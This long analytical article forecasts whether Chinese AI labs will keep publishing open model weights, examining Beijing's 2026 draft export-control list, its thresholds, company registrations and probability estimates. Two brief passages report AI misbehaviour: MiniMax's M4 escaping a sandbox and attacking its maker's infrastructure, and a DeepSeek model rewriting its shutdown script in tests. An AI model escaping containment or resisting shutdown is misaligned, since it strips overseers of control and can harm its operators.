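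The July meetings were a better guide to policy, as the government published its draft export list three months later. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, says officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading AI companies. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had revised the AI items since an early version and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The meetings were probably part of that process. If so, the companies may have won a major concession, because Reuters' sources had described limits on overseas access, but the published draft does not restrict online access.

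### Xi Jinping's speech in July

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi urged countries to encourage open source and sharing. Many people took this as an endorsement of what Chinese developers were already doing. But he also raised practical and existential risks from AI and called for new laws and systems to monitor risk. Trivium China (2026) thought his emphasis on risk could lead to stronger controls on new open-source models and on the distribution of weights.

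A forecaster can support almost any prediction by quoting only one of these themes from the speech. The themes are compatible under tiered governance, since a government can encourage most open releases and still stop a few. The speech included no criteria for deciding which releases to stop.

The setting is slightly better evidence for openness. Cheung and Wang report that 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new Shanghai-based body that mainly offers developing countries access to models. Withdrawing open weights soon afterwards would have embarrassed Beijing. But Beijing could still keep a promise of access by offering cheap online services, which would leave the recipients dependent on a foreign provider.

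### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. The official text, 商务部 (2026), contains a proposed list of controlled technologies and a temporary registration duty that already applies. Chinese commentators nicknamed the announcement the "AI ban", which is misleading.

| | Draft list | Registration duty |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal, open for comment until 15 November | In force since 16 October |
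| What exporters must do | Get a licence for restricted technology and keep prohibited technology in China | Register before exporting anything on the draft list |
| Can the ministry refuse? | Yes, if it adopts the list | The announcement sets out no approval or refusal |
| When it ends | No end date, though the ministries can revise the list | When the revised catalogue takes effect |

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries propose to ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26.

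Exporters have to register in four situations:

1. They transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad.
2. They license it for use abroad.
3. A foreign party becomes its owner or gains control of the owner.
4. The ministry tells them to register for some other reason.

The form covers the technology's exporter, recipient, destination and intended use, and the value of the deal. Exports that had started but not finished by 16 October also count. Companies decide for themselves whether the list covers their technology, according to the spokesperson's answers in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

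None of the four situations mentions publishing weights. The second comes closest, because an open licence lets people abroad use the model, and the spokesperson treated open-sourcing as a way of exporting technology. But the form suits a sale better than a public download, because a developer can't list in advance everyone who will download the model.

The third situation looks like a response to Manus, a Chinese startup that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta that December. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the parties to undo the deal. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine South Wind Window, argues that the case helped turn China's AI export controls into a formal system. If so, the new rules respond to companies leaving China at least as much as to companies publishing their weights.

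### Which models would be restricted?

The thresholds are in the annex to the announcement, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through item by item. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

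Developers rarely publish the first number, but outsiders can estimate it. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. About two of the six come from running the model and four from working out how to adjust it. With *N* active parameters and *D* tokens, the total is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Only active parameters count because many large models, including Kimi K3, use a small part of the network for each token. K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens, which is a guess, then

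$$C \approx 6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{25}$$

K3's initial training used a quarter of the computing needed to reach the threshold. It would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to get there. Later reinforcement learning adds to the total, but it would have to use three times as much computing as the initial training for K3 to reach the threshold.

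The same formula gives a rough check for other models. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens needs about 417 billion active parameters to reach 10^26. To get there, Qwen3.8-Max would have to use more than a sixth of its 2.4 trillion parameters for every token, compared with about one twenty-seventh for K3.

| Model | 10^26 operations | 2 trillion parameters | Global top ten | Restricted type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
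| Kimi K3 | Probably not | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Probably not | Yes, 2.4 trillion | Probably | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | Probably not | No, 1.6 trillion | Yes, according to 荣 | Yes, by rank |

AKE Group's *China* (2026) also reports that K3 ranked third in July, which puts it well inside the top ten. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it wouldn't affect the published weights of any of these three models. It would matter for a similar unreleased model.

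The size test alone would cover few models. Among the open flagships with a known parameter count, only K3, K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max reach 2 trillion. Developers could also keep models just below that size. The ranking test is harder to avoid because its threshold rises as the leading models improve, and it could cover a model of any size that performed well enough. It is also easier to dispute, because companies may disagree about which evaluation is "mainstream" or whether several versions of one American model each take one of the ten places.

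A model's rank can also fall while its developer waits. A company with a 1-trillion-parameter model in tenth place could keep it API-only for a few months and publish the weights once newer models had pushed it out of the top ten. The company would then need no licence under any of the three tests. Waiting doesn't change whether a model meets the size test, though the ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue.

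### Bans based on data and use

The draft also has rules that apply to models of any size or rank. It would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Both terms come from China's data security law, which uses "core data" only for data bearing on national security and the foundations of the economy.

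The draft has similar rules for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It would restrict agent technology that meets certain performance levels, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once, and prohibit high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would also prohibit technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities.

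In the draft data rule, "core" and "important" describe the data a model was trained on, not the model's quality. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a researcher says that the draft puts "core large models" in the prohibited category and "important large models" in the restricted one, which could be misread as a ban on China's best models. A company that trained on public web pages and its own synthetic data would probably avoid both rules, however good its model was.

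Outsiders can't check this, because developers don't publish their training data. Officials could therefore block a particular model by deciding that some of its data was sensitive. The cyber rules may give them similar discretion. Any strong coding model can help find vulnerabilities, so the outcome would depend on whether officials count such models as vulnerability-finding technology or count only tools built for that purpose.

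### Online access and the automatic licence

The spokesperson's answers distinguish between using a Chinese model through a service and receiving the technology itself. For a model in the restricted category, the draft would work like this:

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or hosted software | Outside the controls |
| A light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
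| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| A new open-weight release | Automatic licence or similar help |
| The developer's own cloud overseas | Automatic licence possible |
| A copy installed on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

New releases would still need a licence, even if it is automatic. The spokesperson said the process would be "essentially" a matter of filing and then exporting. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also distinguishes models that are already open, which the draft leaves out, from future ones, which can use the automatic licence. The two lawyers who took part in the consultations still hoped for clearer instructions on how the rules would work in practice.

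The draft is milder towards open releases than Chen's proposal. Chen wanted a security assessment for frontier technology. Under the draft, the developer of an open frontier model would do something closer to the filing Chen suggested for basic technology.

The draft also treats a company that publishes its weights more leniently than one that installs them for a single foreign customer. This suggests that officials mainly want to keep unpublished technology from foreign companies, and see public releases as good for China's standing and its software industry. If their main worry were misuse, they would probably be stricter about public releases, which reach far more potential attackers.

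Developers would have a slightly stronger reason to stay API-only, because online access needs no licence. The difference would be trivial if the automatic licence took a day, but it would matter if approval took two months. Launches could also become harder to prepare. Moonshot worked with hosts before it published Kimi K3's weights. Giving unpublished weights to a foreign host for testing could count as an ordinary restricted export, even if the later public release qualified for an automatic licence.

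### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open releases and overseas licensing. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had only registered. The licensing system was still a draft, so its automatic licence remained untried. Some coverage nevertheless made the registration sound like official permission. The headline *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) suggests that the companies had passed a test, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) refers to an "approval".

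DeepSeek published the weights of V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October, one day after the duty began. If DeepSeek registered this model, and did so before publishing the weights as the rules require, the process took about a day. The state-linked account didn't name the model, so this is only a plausible guess. V4.1-Flash-1017 has 552 billion parameters, far below the size threshold. DeepSeek may have thought the model ranked in the top ten, or may have registered it just to be safe.

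Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a better test, because with 2.8 trillion parameters it is clearly of the restricted type. Moonshot launched it the day after the state-linked account's report. It's unclear whether Moonshot registered. If it did, registration added little or no delay, since the weights followed about as quickly as K3's had. If it didn't, Moonshot either believed the duty didn't cover open releases or ignored it. A statement from Moonshot or MOFCOM would help forecasters, because each possibility has different implications for the next large model.

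### After the comment period

Token Runner found no revised draft or final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October, when the comment period had 18 days left. A final catalogue would end the registration duty and bring the licensing system into force, so it is worth checking for one before making any forecast after 15 November.

Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4 launched without weights in the eight days after comments on the draft closed. Qwen4-Max has about 2.4 trillion parameters, so it would be a restricted model under the draft. These two launches could be a starting point in looking for evidence of a quiet instruction from Beijing.

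But both launches fit the companies' earlier behaviour. A government instruction to withhold weights would become more plausible if Z.ai held back GLM-5.4's weights for much longer than the two weeks it took to release GLM-5.3's, especially if Moonshot or DeepSeek also launched a flagship model without weights.

DeepSeek's release policy of 3 December has three levels, like Chen's proposal. DeepSeek could have borrowed the structure from the Chinese debate, developed it with officials, or copied it from American companies' safety frameworks, which also use levels.

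### Routine paperwork or a way to stop releases?

Supporters of the first reading can point to how the government has presented and designed the rules. MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it has updated the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 谢 and 黄 (2026) repeat the ministry's statement that most AI technology will remain free to export. 玉渊谭天 notes that the spokesperson spent more time on what the rules exclude than on what they cover. Officials also consulted the companies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within a week.

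The second reading is based on what officials could do with the same rules. Webster had already concluded that Beijing could stop a release whenever it wanted, but the announcement makes that power easier to use on a single model. Developers must now tell the ministry about listed exports beforehand, and the ministry can extend that duty to new situations by notice. Once the catalogue is final, officials could refuse one release without banning open weights in general. They could also leave the list unchanged and stop treating open releases as automatically allowed.

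In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok's American business, the same two ministries added content-recommendation technology to the catalogue. ByteDance said it would comply, which gave Beijing a say over any deal that included TikTok's algorithm. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also describes the new proposals as part of the contest with Washington.

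The two readings are compatible, and smooth approvals barely help to choose between them. Suppose that under a purely routine system every open release goes through, while under a selective one officials refuse one in 20. The chance of seeing five approvals in a row under the selective system is

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

Five approvals are only about 1.3 times as likely under the routine system as under one that sometimes refuses. A single refusal would rule out the routine system. The most informative case will be a model that officials have a reason to stop, and neither of the two known registrations clearly involved such a model.

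So far, officials' actions fit the routine reading, though they have also made it easier to act as the other reading predicts. The announcement suggests that any future closure is more likely to begin with officials refusing a licence for one model than with a general ban. It is weaker evidence that a closure is near, because a government about to end open releases would have little reason to promise them automatic licences.

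### What to watch for next

Some of the most important signs may never become public. MiniMax and Z.ai are listed companies, so they would probably have to tell investors if the government blocked a major product, but DeepSeek and Moonshot are private.

| Event | What it would mean | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| MOFCOM refuses a licence for an open flagship | The state has stopped a release | The model used prohibited data, so the refusal may not apply to others |
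| Approval takes more than 30 working days | The automatic licence isn't working automatically | Delays are common when a new system starts |
| The final catalogue drops the automatic licence for open releases | Every restricted flagship needs a real review | Officials replace it with an equally quick procedure |
| The ministry adds a security test to the automatic licence | Frontier models face the assessment that Chen proposed | The test is a formality |
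| A restricted type of model moves to the prohibited list | Developers can't legally publish new models of that type | The change covers only a narrow use, such as defence |
| Several developers cite approval when they delay weights | The process is slowing releases | They use it as an excuse for delays of their own |

The 30-day limit comes from China's existing technology export rules, which give officials 30 working days to decide on an ordinary application. That is about six weeks, which is three times the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro but well within the 90-day window.

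Outsiders will probably be able to check the wording of the final catalogue before any of the other events. Its sentence on open-source releases matters more than its thresholds. If the ministries lowered the size limit to 500 billion parameters but kept a working automatic licence, developers would have more forms to fill in, but downloaders might notice no difference. If they kept the limit at 2 trillion and removed the automatic licence, Moonshot would need a full review before it could publish another Kimi model the size of K3.

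## How to estimate the chance of closure now

The final export catalogue will matter, but most forecasts made since April 2026 are based instead on training costs, the political value of openness, or the danger of the models.

### Forecasts about money

In April, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that Chinese developers would stop releasing the weights of their best models because they needed revenue. Alibaba and Z.ai had just launched closed models, and investors were putting far more money into American labs. Gulf investors, for instance, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai but some $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The article added that even a "mindblowing" DeepSeek V4 would not undercut its forecast, because it would not change the other labs' finances.

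ChinaTalk has been right about Alibaba and wrong so far about the others. Z.ai published GLM-5.1's weights within days, and Moonshot later opened a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Investors also proved willing to pay. *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026) reported in September that DeepSeek was preparing a Shanghai listing at a valuation of about $74 billion. According to Peng, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion by October with Tencent's backing.

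The cost argument could still prove right. Cheung and Wang put 2025 AI spending at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology companies and under $40 billion for China's. Twelve billion dollars doesn't close that gap, and new shareholders may ask why the company gives its product away.

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expected Chinese open labs to run into funding trouble "as soon as later this year", with the effects on their models visible three to nine months later. If the trouble began in December 2026, the effects would appear between March and September 2027. DeepSeek's funding round counts against the forecast, but it is too early to score it. Lambert was also predicting weaker models, whose weights a developer could still publish.

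A 19 April commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) was more optimistic, predicting that Chinese open models would dominate for years despite Alibaba's retreat. It called DeepSeek "the next real test", and DeepSeek published V4-Pro's weights five days later.

### Forecasts about politics

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that openness has too many political advantages for the Communist Party to abandon it. The Strategist reports his view in one sentence and doesn't list the advantages. The state has not since banned the release of model weights, which supports his view. But his argument does little to help predict whether a company will close a model for its own reasons, as Alibaba apparently did with Qwen4-Max.

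The Strategist itself forecasts "a bit of both". It points out that Xi's phrase "open source and openness" dates from 2017, and that state media have applied it to cloud computing, data sets and chip designs as well as models. Beijing could therefore stop the release of the most powerful models without abandoning the slogan. This forecast fits the record best, partly because it is so broad that it would be true whether developers withheld one flagship in ten or nine in ten.

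Some forecasts are even harder to test. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute wrote that China's generosity with its models "was always temporary", but gave no date. Catherine Thorbecke argued in an October column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that Beijing wasn't stopping the flow of models but was making clear that it could. The first of those two claims has held for six weeks.

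In July, Gradient Flow made a more modest prediction in *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. It didn't expect Chinese open models to disappear, but advised businesses to stop assuming that every new one would come with weights immediately. That was good advice, because Qwen4-Max, GLM-5.4 and MiniMax's M4, all launched since mid-November, came without weights on the first day.

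### Forecasts about danger

Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post in July that China might decide that models as risky as Anthropic's Mythos are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". GLM-5.3 is evidence against this, because Z.ai published it even though it came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own hacking test. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the weights were downloadable in the same week that Beijing was proposing controls on vulnerability-finding technology.

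Webster expects the state to clamp down only if risks that can't be mitigated outweigh the benefits of openness, and nothing has contradicted that forecast. Outsiders can't observe how officials weigh the two, but they can see whether developers are finding ways to reduce the risks. Guancha reports, for example, that Alibaba and Tencent have both said they will weaken their advanced models' cyberattack abilities to make open release safer.

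MiniMax's M4 is a better test because the company described alarming results. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax said M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes, escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attacked the company's own infrastructure. *MiniMax M4* (TrustList, 2026) reports that the public version has reduced cyber abilities and that a separate Cyber edition will go only to approved security researchers. MiniMax promised to publish the public version's weights after safety tests that it hoped to finish within weeks.

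If MiniMax keeps that promise, M4 will count as open, even though people who download it will get a weaker model than the approved researchers. If the weights never appear, that will be the first real evidence for Witzke's forecast.

### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster considers four possible triggers for a state clampdown.

**Dissent** is the least likely, because the state already monitors the platforms that a dissident would need to reach people.

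**Cyberattacks** are more plausible, but an attacker would need expertise, computing power and a reason to attack China as well as a dangerous model. Webster asks whether any group lacks only a better open model. Even an attack on another country could damage China's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did, if investigators traced it to a Chinese model.

Events in the autumn were a partial test. On 30 October, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that people had started calling "Black October", Interconnects published Lambert's post *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights within a week.

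**Biological or chemical misuse** could change leaders' minds quickly. Webster thinks that even a laboratory proof of concept might get their attention. Officials could still require safeguards instead of imposing a ban.

**An American accident** could serve as a warning to Beijing. Webster cites Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks a major incident could lead officials to stop only the most advanced open releases. On 26 July, Tech Policy Press ran a podcast about the political effects of OpenAI's involvement in a hack of Hugging Face. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights to Hugging Face the next day, so that incident evidently wasn't enough to stop the release.

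The first warning could also come from a Chinese model. In tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). People who download the weights don't get those guardrails, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for open weights.

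### Why being behind lets officials wait

Officials in a country that trails can let others discover the dangers, then block a release or require safeguards before a domestic model catches up. Waiting is safe as long as

$$\text{gap} > \text{time to notice the danger} + \text{time to act}$$

The relevant gap is how far Chinese models trail American ones in the dangerous skill. Webster uses the Silicon Valley consensus of six months, and general benchmarks suggest three to four. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder has put China two years behind because it has only 5% of America's computing power, but officials can learn little from that estimate about when a particular skill will appear.

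The dates after Mythos give a rough measure of whether officials could write a new rule in time. Anthropic announced the preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days later. MOFCOM published its draft export list on 16 October, 192 days after Mythos. A rule that officials began writing after seeing Mythos would therefore have come too late, though they could still have phoned Z.ai and asked it to withhold the weights.

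The final catalogue would shorten the time officials need to act. With a licensing system in place, they could refuse a single model within about six weeks, so they could wait even with a gap of three months. This may be one reason to build such a system without intending to use it soon.

If the gap closes, officials would lose the advance warning it gives them and have to rely on tests before release. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that without reliable measures of dangerous capabilities, some judgments may be wrong. Officials could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. The chance of closure would probably rise, because officials have more reason to be cautious when they can't recall a model after its release.

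The gap could also narrow if American companies slow down. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that OpenAI had paused some internal training for safety reasons and that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. That two-month delay equals half of a four-month lead.

### The arithmetic, with illustrative numbers

An estimate can start from the release record. The rule of succession, used earlier for Qwen4-Max, gives the chance that the next flagship will be withheld:

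$$P = \frac{\text{withheld} + 1}{\text{total} + 2}$$

For the seven developers together, 14 of 50 flagships were withheld, which gives 29%. The individual records are more useful.

| Developer | Flagships withheld | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Z.ai | 0 of 7 | 11% |
| MiniMax | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| Moonshot | 1 of 8 | 20% |
| Alibaba | 6 of 10 | 58% |

Moonshot's figure is probably too high, since its one closed flagship came out in the same month as R1. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because the count leaves out two models listed on its website, M3 and M3.1 Flash.

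A forecaster then adjusts the estimate for new signs. The likelihood ratio of a sign is the chance of seeing it if closure is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if closure isn't coming. It multiplies the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen. Suppose the starting estimate is 20% and a sign is three times as likely before a closure:

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times 3 = 0.75 \qquad P = \frac{0.75}{1 + 0.75} \approx 43\%$$

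A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 lowers the estimate.

The company and the state could each cause a closure. If the company risk is 20%, the state risk is 15% and the two are independent, then

$$P(\text{either}) = 1 - 0.80 \times 0.85 = 32\%$$

These inputs only illustrate the method. A real forecast needs a reason for each of them.

### DeepSeek in 2027

Take the model question for DeepSeek: will it launch a flagship in 2027 and leave its weights unpublished 90 days later?

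**Base rate.** DeepSeek launches about five flagships a year, so the 8% chance for one flagship understates the risk for the year. Applying the rule to five in a row, with each open release added to the record, gives

$$P(\text{all five open}) = \frac{11}{12} \times \frac{12}{13} \times \frac{13}{14} \times \frac{14}{15} \times \frac{15}{16} = \frac{11}{16} \approx 69\%$$

That implies a 31% chance of at least one closure, which seems high for a company that has never withheld a flagship. The rule adds one imaginary failure, which has a large effect on a record of only ten. Excluding Alibaba, the seven developers launched 27 flagships after an open one and withheld none. The same calculation on that record gives a 28/33 chance that the next five will all be open, or a 15% chance of at least one closure. That larger record is the better starting point for DeepSeek, whose business is more like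 Moonshot's or Z.ai's than Alibaba's.

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December makes closure somewhat more likely. TechNode notes that DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each risk area, so a model that trails overall could still reach the strictest level for hacking alone. A model at the middle level (L2) also needs approval from an internal ethics committee. Zhidx's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) adds that DeepSeek must consider releasing such a model in stages, which could delay its full release further.

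But a company that intended to stay open might well publish the same policy, since its rivals are announcing safety measures too. Suppose the chance of seeing the policy is 45% if DeepSeek will withhold a flagship in 2027 and 30% if it won't. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the company risk from 15% to 21%.

DeepSeek's new funding gets a ratio of 1 because it makes the company's need for revenue less urgent but makes the company more answerable to investors, and it's unclear which effect is larger.

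**State risk.** Officials are not known to have blocked any of the 36 open flagships. The rule of succession gives a 3% chance that they block the next one and a 12% chance that they block at least one of the next five. Halving the 12% to 6% seems reasonable, because officials could demand safeguards instead of refusing release, and a model they held for two months and then released wouldn't count as blocked. The estimate shouldn't go much lower, because models are becoming more dangerous and most of the record predates the registration duty.

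Other defensible inputs lead to quite different answers:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 7% | 15% | 31% |
| Ratio for the December policy | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Company risk | 7% | 21% | 48% |
| State risk | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| **Either** | **9%** | **26%** | **55%** |

The low base rate assumes that chip shortages limit DeepSeek to two flagships in 2027. The high one uses only DeepSeek's own record. About 25% is a sensible central estimate, but 15% or 35% wouldn't be an obvious mistake.

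### All five developers in 2027

The estimate starts with a separate risk of withholding a flagship for each of the five leading open developers. DeepSeek's risk is about 20%. Moonshot's is 15%, slightly above the roughly 13% that the larger record suggests for four flagships, because it still has to settle its terms with the big clouds. Z.ai and MiniMax are at 20% each because both have postponed their latest weights for safety reasons. Alibaba is at 90% because it withholds more than half of its flagships and will probably launch several. The estimate also includes a 4% chance of a general state order that makes all five withhold a flagship. For simplicity, it leaves out orders against single companies.

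| Event in 2027 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five withholds a flagship | 96% |
| At least three do | 18% |
| All five do | 4% |

The first event is nearly certain because of Alibaba, so news of it would tell forecasters almost nothing. The last event, "all five", depends almost entirely on the state order, so a 10% chance of such an order implies about a 10% chance of the event. The middle estimate is probably a little low, since a shared shortage of money or chips could lead several companies to make the same choice.

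Even "all five" is less than a complete end to open releases. Each company could withhold one flagship and publish the others.

### Three ways to get the estimate wrong

**Forecasters can mistakenly count one event several times.** At least five news outlets covered DeepSeek's December policy. A forecaster who applied the ratio of 1.5 to each article would raise DeepSeek's company risk from 15% to 57%, when the policy justifies only 21%. The mistake is harder to spot when the events look different. The delay to GLM-5.4, the delay to M4, Alibaba's and Tencent's cyber restrictions and DeepSeek's policy may all have happened because Chinese models have become better at hacking. A forecaster who has already adjusted for that cause should adjust very little for each new example of it.

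**Treating companies as independent when one order could stop them all.** Suppose there is a 15% chance of a state order that would stop all five developers. Someone who gave each company its own independent 15% risk would get

$$P(\text{all five}) = 0.15^5 \approx 0.008\% \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.85^5 \approx 56\%$$

The correct answer to both is 15%. The mistake makes a general closure look almost impossible and a single closure look far too likely.

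**Reading each delay as closure.** Developers launched flagships with a promise of later weights in two of the 14 cases where they withheld them and six of the 36 where they published them. The likelihood ratio is therefore

$$\frac{2/14}{6/36} \approx 0.9$$

If a developer promises to release weights later, the estimate should barely change unless the delay becomes long. Except for Baidu's Ernie 4.5, which took 106 days, no flagship whose weights were eventually released is known to have taken more than about five weeks. If M4's weights are still missing after 45 days, a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favor of closure would be reasonable. The record alone would support a higher ratio, but safety testing before release is new and could lengthen delays. Developers failed to release the weights in two of the eight cases where they had promised to, so the rule of succession puts the risk that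 M4's weights will be withheld at 30%. A ratio of 10 would raise it to 81%.

### What to monitor

The ratios below are judgments, and they multiply the odds. Any percentages in the table start from the central estimates for DeepSeek, which are 21% for company risk and 6% for state risk. Signs with the same cause should count only once.

| Sign | Where to look | How far to move |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4's weights are missing on 7 January, or M4's on 17 January | The developer's Hugging Face page | × 10 for that model, × 1.5 for the developer's 2027 question |
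| DeepSeek launches a flagship with no weights and no promised date | Launch notice and Hugging Face, after a week | Company risk × 3, to 44% |
| DeepSeek publishes the weights of a model it rates L2 or L3 | The risk statement that its policy requires in each model card | Company risk × 0.5, to 12% |
| Moonshot's revenue talks with the big clouds fail | Company statements and the clouds' model lists | × 1.5 for Moonshot |
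| Alibaba withholds another Max model | Qwen's release log | No change for other companies |
| The best Chinese model comes within a month of the American frontier | Epoch AI's index and government cyber tests | State risk × 2, to 11% |
| The final catalogue has no automatic licence for open releases | MOFCOM's website | State risk × 4, to 20% |
| Beijing blames a serious attack on a Chinese open model | Official statements, not press speculation | State risk × 3, to 16% |
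| A developer opens a model above 2 trillion parameters under the final catalogue | Hugging Face and stock exchange filings | State risk × 0.7, to 4% |
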